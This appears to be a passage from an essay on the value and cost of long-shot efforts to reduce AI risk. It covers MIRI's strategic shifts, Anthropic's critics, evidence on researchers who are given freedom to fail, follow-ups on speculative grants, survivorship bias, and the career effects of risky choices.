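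Anthropic's critics think this success has made the danger worse. Kokotajlo told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence, and METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled the speed at which its models were improving. If Anthropic had failed in its first year, OpenAI would have one fewer rival, though a company that took Anthropic's place might have cared less about safety. Jan Kulveit's warning about projects that do harm by succeeding applies here, but nobody can check whether it came true, because we can't observe a world without Anthropic.

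Many newer organisations are too young to judge at all. The reprogenetics project, for example, could not show its main result for decades.

### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI has been making unusual bets since 2000, before any of these organisations existed. Its founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Eliezer Yudkowsky then looked into the problem and decided they were completely wrong. From about 2003 the institute worked on making such AI safe. It later came to think that the original project could have been disastrous if it had succeeded, so its slow start was lucky.

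From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly tried to build a community of people who would think carefully about existential risk. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", mathematical research on what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about a world that includes the system itself.

Urgency affected MIRI's plans more directly in 2017. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) describes how its senior staff concluded that an early AGI was more likely than they had thought, partly because AI research had become visibly more exciting and better funded. The same year, MIRI began a new research programme and kept most of the results private. Nate Soares was most excited by the programme's attempt to find new foundations for AI that people could align. This work avoided gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train nearly all modern AI. Success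 would have given the world a different way of building AI, but partial success would have been worth much less.

Three years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He said that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was slow. He argued that alignment researchers face a deadline, so those whose work is going too slowly should drop it and look for something with a real chance. MIRI therefore treated slow progress as a reason to abandon a long shot, whereas most people use it to justify starting one.

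Stopping after three years was a considerable achievement, since many founders of failing projects never do. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the work. Still, Soares could not say whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or his team had carried out the idea badly. Outsiders could learn even less from the failure because they had seen little of the research. Such secrecy helps keep dangerous ideas from spreading, but it also means another team could repeat the same mistake.

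MIRI then spent about two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it began moving towards policy and public communication, and it announced the new strategy in January 2024. Later that year it said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now wanted governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It thought this plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other it knew of.

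One staff member recorded a dissent, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at public persuasion, and that technical work in support of safety standards would achieve more over the next one to three years than a push for major regulation. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was harsher, predicting that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

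The first half of that prediction looks doubtful after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recalls that the book became a bestseller and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. Some members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. Reviewers were more divided, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, considered the argument far from settled. No government has halted AI development. The second half of the prediction looks even more doubtful, because the number of technical safety researchers kept growing, though it might have grown faster without MIRI's pessimism.

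During MIRI's fundraiser in late 2025, a sceptical donor asked for a list of its results and what each had cost. An employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI's supporters pay for experiments that nobody else is trying, with "lots of stuff that doesn't pan out and the occasional home run". The employee called the agent foundations research and the book clear successes, and thought the failed research push had been absolutely the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. The employee also said that smaller and clearer projects had worked more often than large or vague ones.

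An employee chose both the list and the standard for success, which may have inflated the record of two successes out of three, an excellent rate for long shots. The agent foundations work counts as a success because other researchers took up its ideas, but those ideas have not yet made any advanced AI safe. The donor asked how anyone could tell that a project had reached its goal and that the goal was worth reaching, and did not get much of an answer. That question applies to at least $32 million of spending, since MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024.

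About 350 other donors gave to the fundraiser, which brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds, towards a target of $6 million. Two later gifts added $12.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The larger, of $10 million, came from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. MIRI roughly tripled its reserves and has since started new experiments, including AI StopWatch, which it describes as a dedicated channel for news and analysis about AI. An organisation that takes on risky projects can thus depend on a few large gifts.

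Even humanity's survival would be only weak evidence that MIRI had helped. If MIRI's work lowered the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, humanity would survive 81% of the time with MIRI and 80% of the time without it. Someone who thought it 50% likely that MIRI had this effect should raise that estimate to only about 50.3% after seeing humanity survive. The same is true of every resignation, protest and organisation described here, and of the dependable jobs that people give up for them. Researchers can count readers, laws, papers and careers, but they cannot yet measure changes in existential risk.

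### Scientists with room to fail

In fields with measurable results, economists can compare people who had more freedom to take risks with people who had less. The best-known comparison is "Incentives and Creativity" (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. 80,000 Hours bases its favourable view of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute on this paper.

The Hughes institute mainly funds individual scientists rather than particular projects. At the time of the study, it appointed them for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, and provided money to wind down their work if it dropped them. The standard government grant was shorter, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew without early results. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in the mid-1990s with several hundred others who had won prestigious prizes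 early in their careers but depended on standard grants. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Hughes scientists.

| Output of the Hughes scientists | Compared with similar scientists on standard grants |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 96% more |
| Flops, papers cited less than the scientist's own weakest earlier work | 35% more |

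The Hughes scientists had more hits and more flops, as a theory of risk-taking would predict, but they also wrote more papers. Per paper, they were about 40% more likely than other scientists to have a hit and about as likely to have a flop. On these figures, the freedom to fail mostly raised the chance of a hit, rather than spreading results equally in both directions, so it would have been attractive even to someone with no deadline and no interest in variance.

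The Hughes scientists also tended to explore newer topics, which suggests that they used their freedom to try different things. But the institute chooses outstanding people, and matching scientists on past papers cannot fully correct for that. The Hughes scientists also received more money and prestige, and other scientists may cite a famous laboratory more readily.

All of these scientists were already excellent, so the result supports giving proven researchers several secure years. It is much weaker evidence that a beginner should leave university to work alone on six months' savings. The Hughes scientists had a salary, colleagues and help with the transition if their funding ended. People who try long-shot projects on existential risk often have none of these, so a funder who wants more bold work could provide them instead of urging people to be braver. MIRI has tried to give itself similar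 security by keeping two years of spending in reserve.

Success is harder to recognise in alignment theory than in biology, so giving alignment theorists more freedom could produce as many failures as in biology but fewer recognised successes.

### Following up speculative grants

Few people who fund speculative projects publish how those projects turned out. In "2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees" (2021), the forecaster Nuño Sempere followed up on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small sums to people and groups working on AI safety and other risks to the long-term future. He compared what 23 grantees had done with their money to what the fund had hoped for. He left out a few others because he had a conflict of interest.

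| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (65%) did at least as well as expected. He could not judge another six, so the rate for all 23 could be anywhere from 48%, if those six all did worse than expected, to 74%, if none did. Those six were also larger on average, at about $48,000 against $30,000, and made up more than a third of the money.

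This is a far better record than the 90% failure rate that Karnofsky was willing to accept at Open Philanthropy, so most of the grants were probably not long shots in his sense. Someone who receives $30,000 to study for a year or write a few papers will usually do it, and a grant can meet its expectations without reducing any risk. To test hits-based giving properly, an evaluator would need to know how much good the best one or two grants did, which nobody can measure.

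Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has been unusually open about his grants. In December 2021 he gave about $1.5 million to some forty projects in the first round of ACX Grants, ranging from medical research to political campaigns. He later published follow-ups on that round and the next. These rely mainly on grantees' accounts of their progress, and grantees who hope for more money have a reason to describe a failed project as delayed. His reports are most useful for showing what happened to individual projects, including disappointing ones, and less useful for calculating a success rate to compare with Sempere's.

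Missing reports distort people's impression of long shots more than exaggerated reports do. Suppose 100 people leave their jobs for ambitious projects and ten succeed. All ten give interviews, but only one in ten of the others writes about what went wrong. A newcomer who reads every account will find ten successes and nine failures, and may conclude that such projects work about half the time. Spectacular failures like FTX get plenty of attention, so the failures that go unreported are mostly quiet ones, such as a theory that led nowhere, a group that ran out of money, or a grantee who went back to programming.

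The cases in this history have the same bias. Coxon, Kokotajlo and MIRI are here because many people noticed them. Anyone who resigned in September 2026 and whose announcement got only 200 views is missing. A funder could correct much of this bias with little effort by asking every grantee to name a result that would count as failure when the money arrives, and to publish a page on the outcome two years later.

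### What the bet costs the person who makes it

Long shots may set people back less than they fear, at least in ordinary careers. Economists had long puzzled over why people start businesses, since the self-employed typically earn less than comparable employees. In "Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship" (2016), Manso argued that comparing incomes at a single point in time includes the low early earnings from many failing businesses but misses their owners' recovery after they quit. He used a survey that has followed thousands of Americans born between 1957 and 1964 through their working lives. More than half of those who tried self-employment gave it up within two years, and they then earned about as much as similar people who had never tried it. Those who continued longer tended to earn more than employees.

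Manso could not assign people to self-employment at random, so those who tried it may have been more confident or had richer families, in ways the survey did not capture. Most of them ran ordinary businesses. Employers may find two years spent on an unpublished theory of alignment harder to assess than two years as a self-employed builder. People like Alice Blair, who left a degree unfinished, face a different disadvantage.

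The economist Steven Levitt randomised large decisions by persuading people to toss a coin. "Heads or Tails" (2021) describes a website where people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, could toss a virtual coin. They tossed it more than 20,000 times, and Levitt later asked them what they had done and how happy they were. Those whose coin came up for change were about 25% more likely to make one. Six months later, among people facing important decisions, those whose coin came up for change were happier on average than those whose coin came up against it.

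Participants didn't have to follow the coin toss, so Levitt estimated the effect on those whose choice it changed. For important decisions, making a change seemed to raise their happiness by about two points on a ten-point scale. That effect is very large, but the estimate is imprecise because the coin changed only a minority of choices. Levitt concluded that people may be too cautious about major changes.

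The experiment applies best to someone who is torn. Its volunteers had been unable to choose, which suggests that they saw good reasons on both sides, and they were willing to let a website decide. The results apply less well to someone who is content in a dependable job but feels guilty about not doing something bolder. Many participants also never answered the later surveys, and people whose change had gone badly may have been less willing to report it. Six months is also too short to show how some changes turn out. Someone who leaves a job to start a research organisation may still have savings and enthusiasm at that point, with the hardest part ahead.

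Levitt measured happiness, and a person can be happier in a new job that does less good. His result helps someone who thinks a project is worthwhile but is afraid of regretting it, though it doesn't help them find out whether the project is worthwhile.

Manso's more comforting result also depends on having many years to recover. Suppose someone with 40 working years left spends two of them on a venture at half pay, which costs them one year's income. If the venture has a 10% chance of raising their income by half for the remaining 38 years, the average gain is 1.9 years' income, which is more than the cost. If they expect AI to end ordinary careers in five years, only three years remain after the attempt, and the average gain falls to 0.15 of a year's income. The attempt still costs a full year's income, which is now a fifth of everything they expected to earn.
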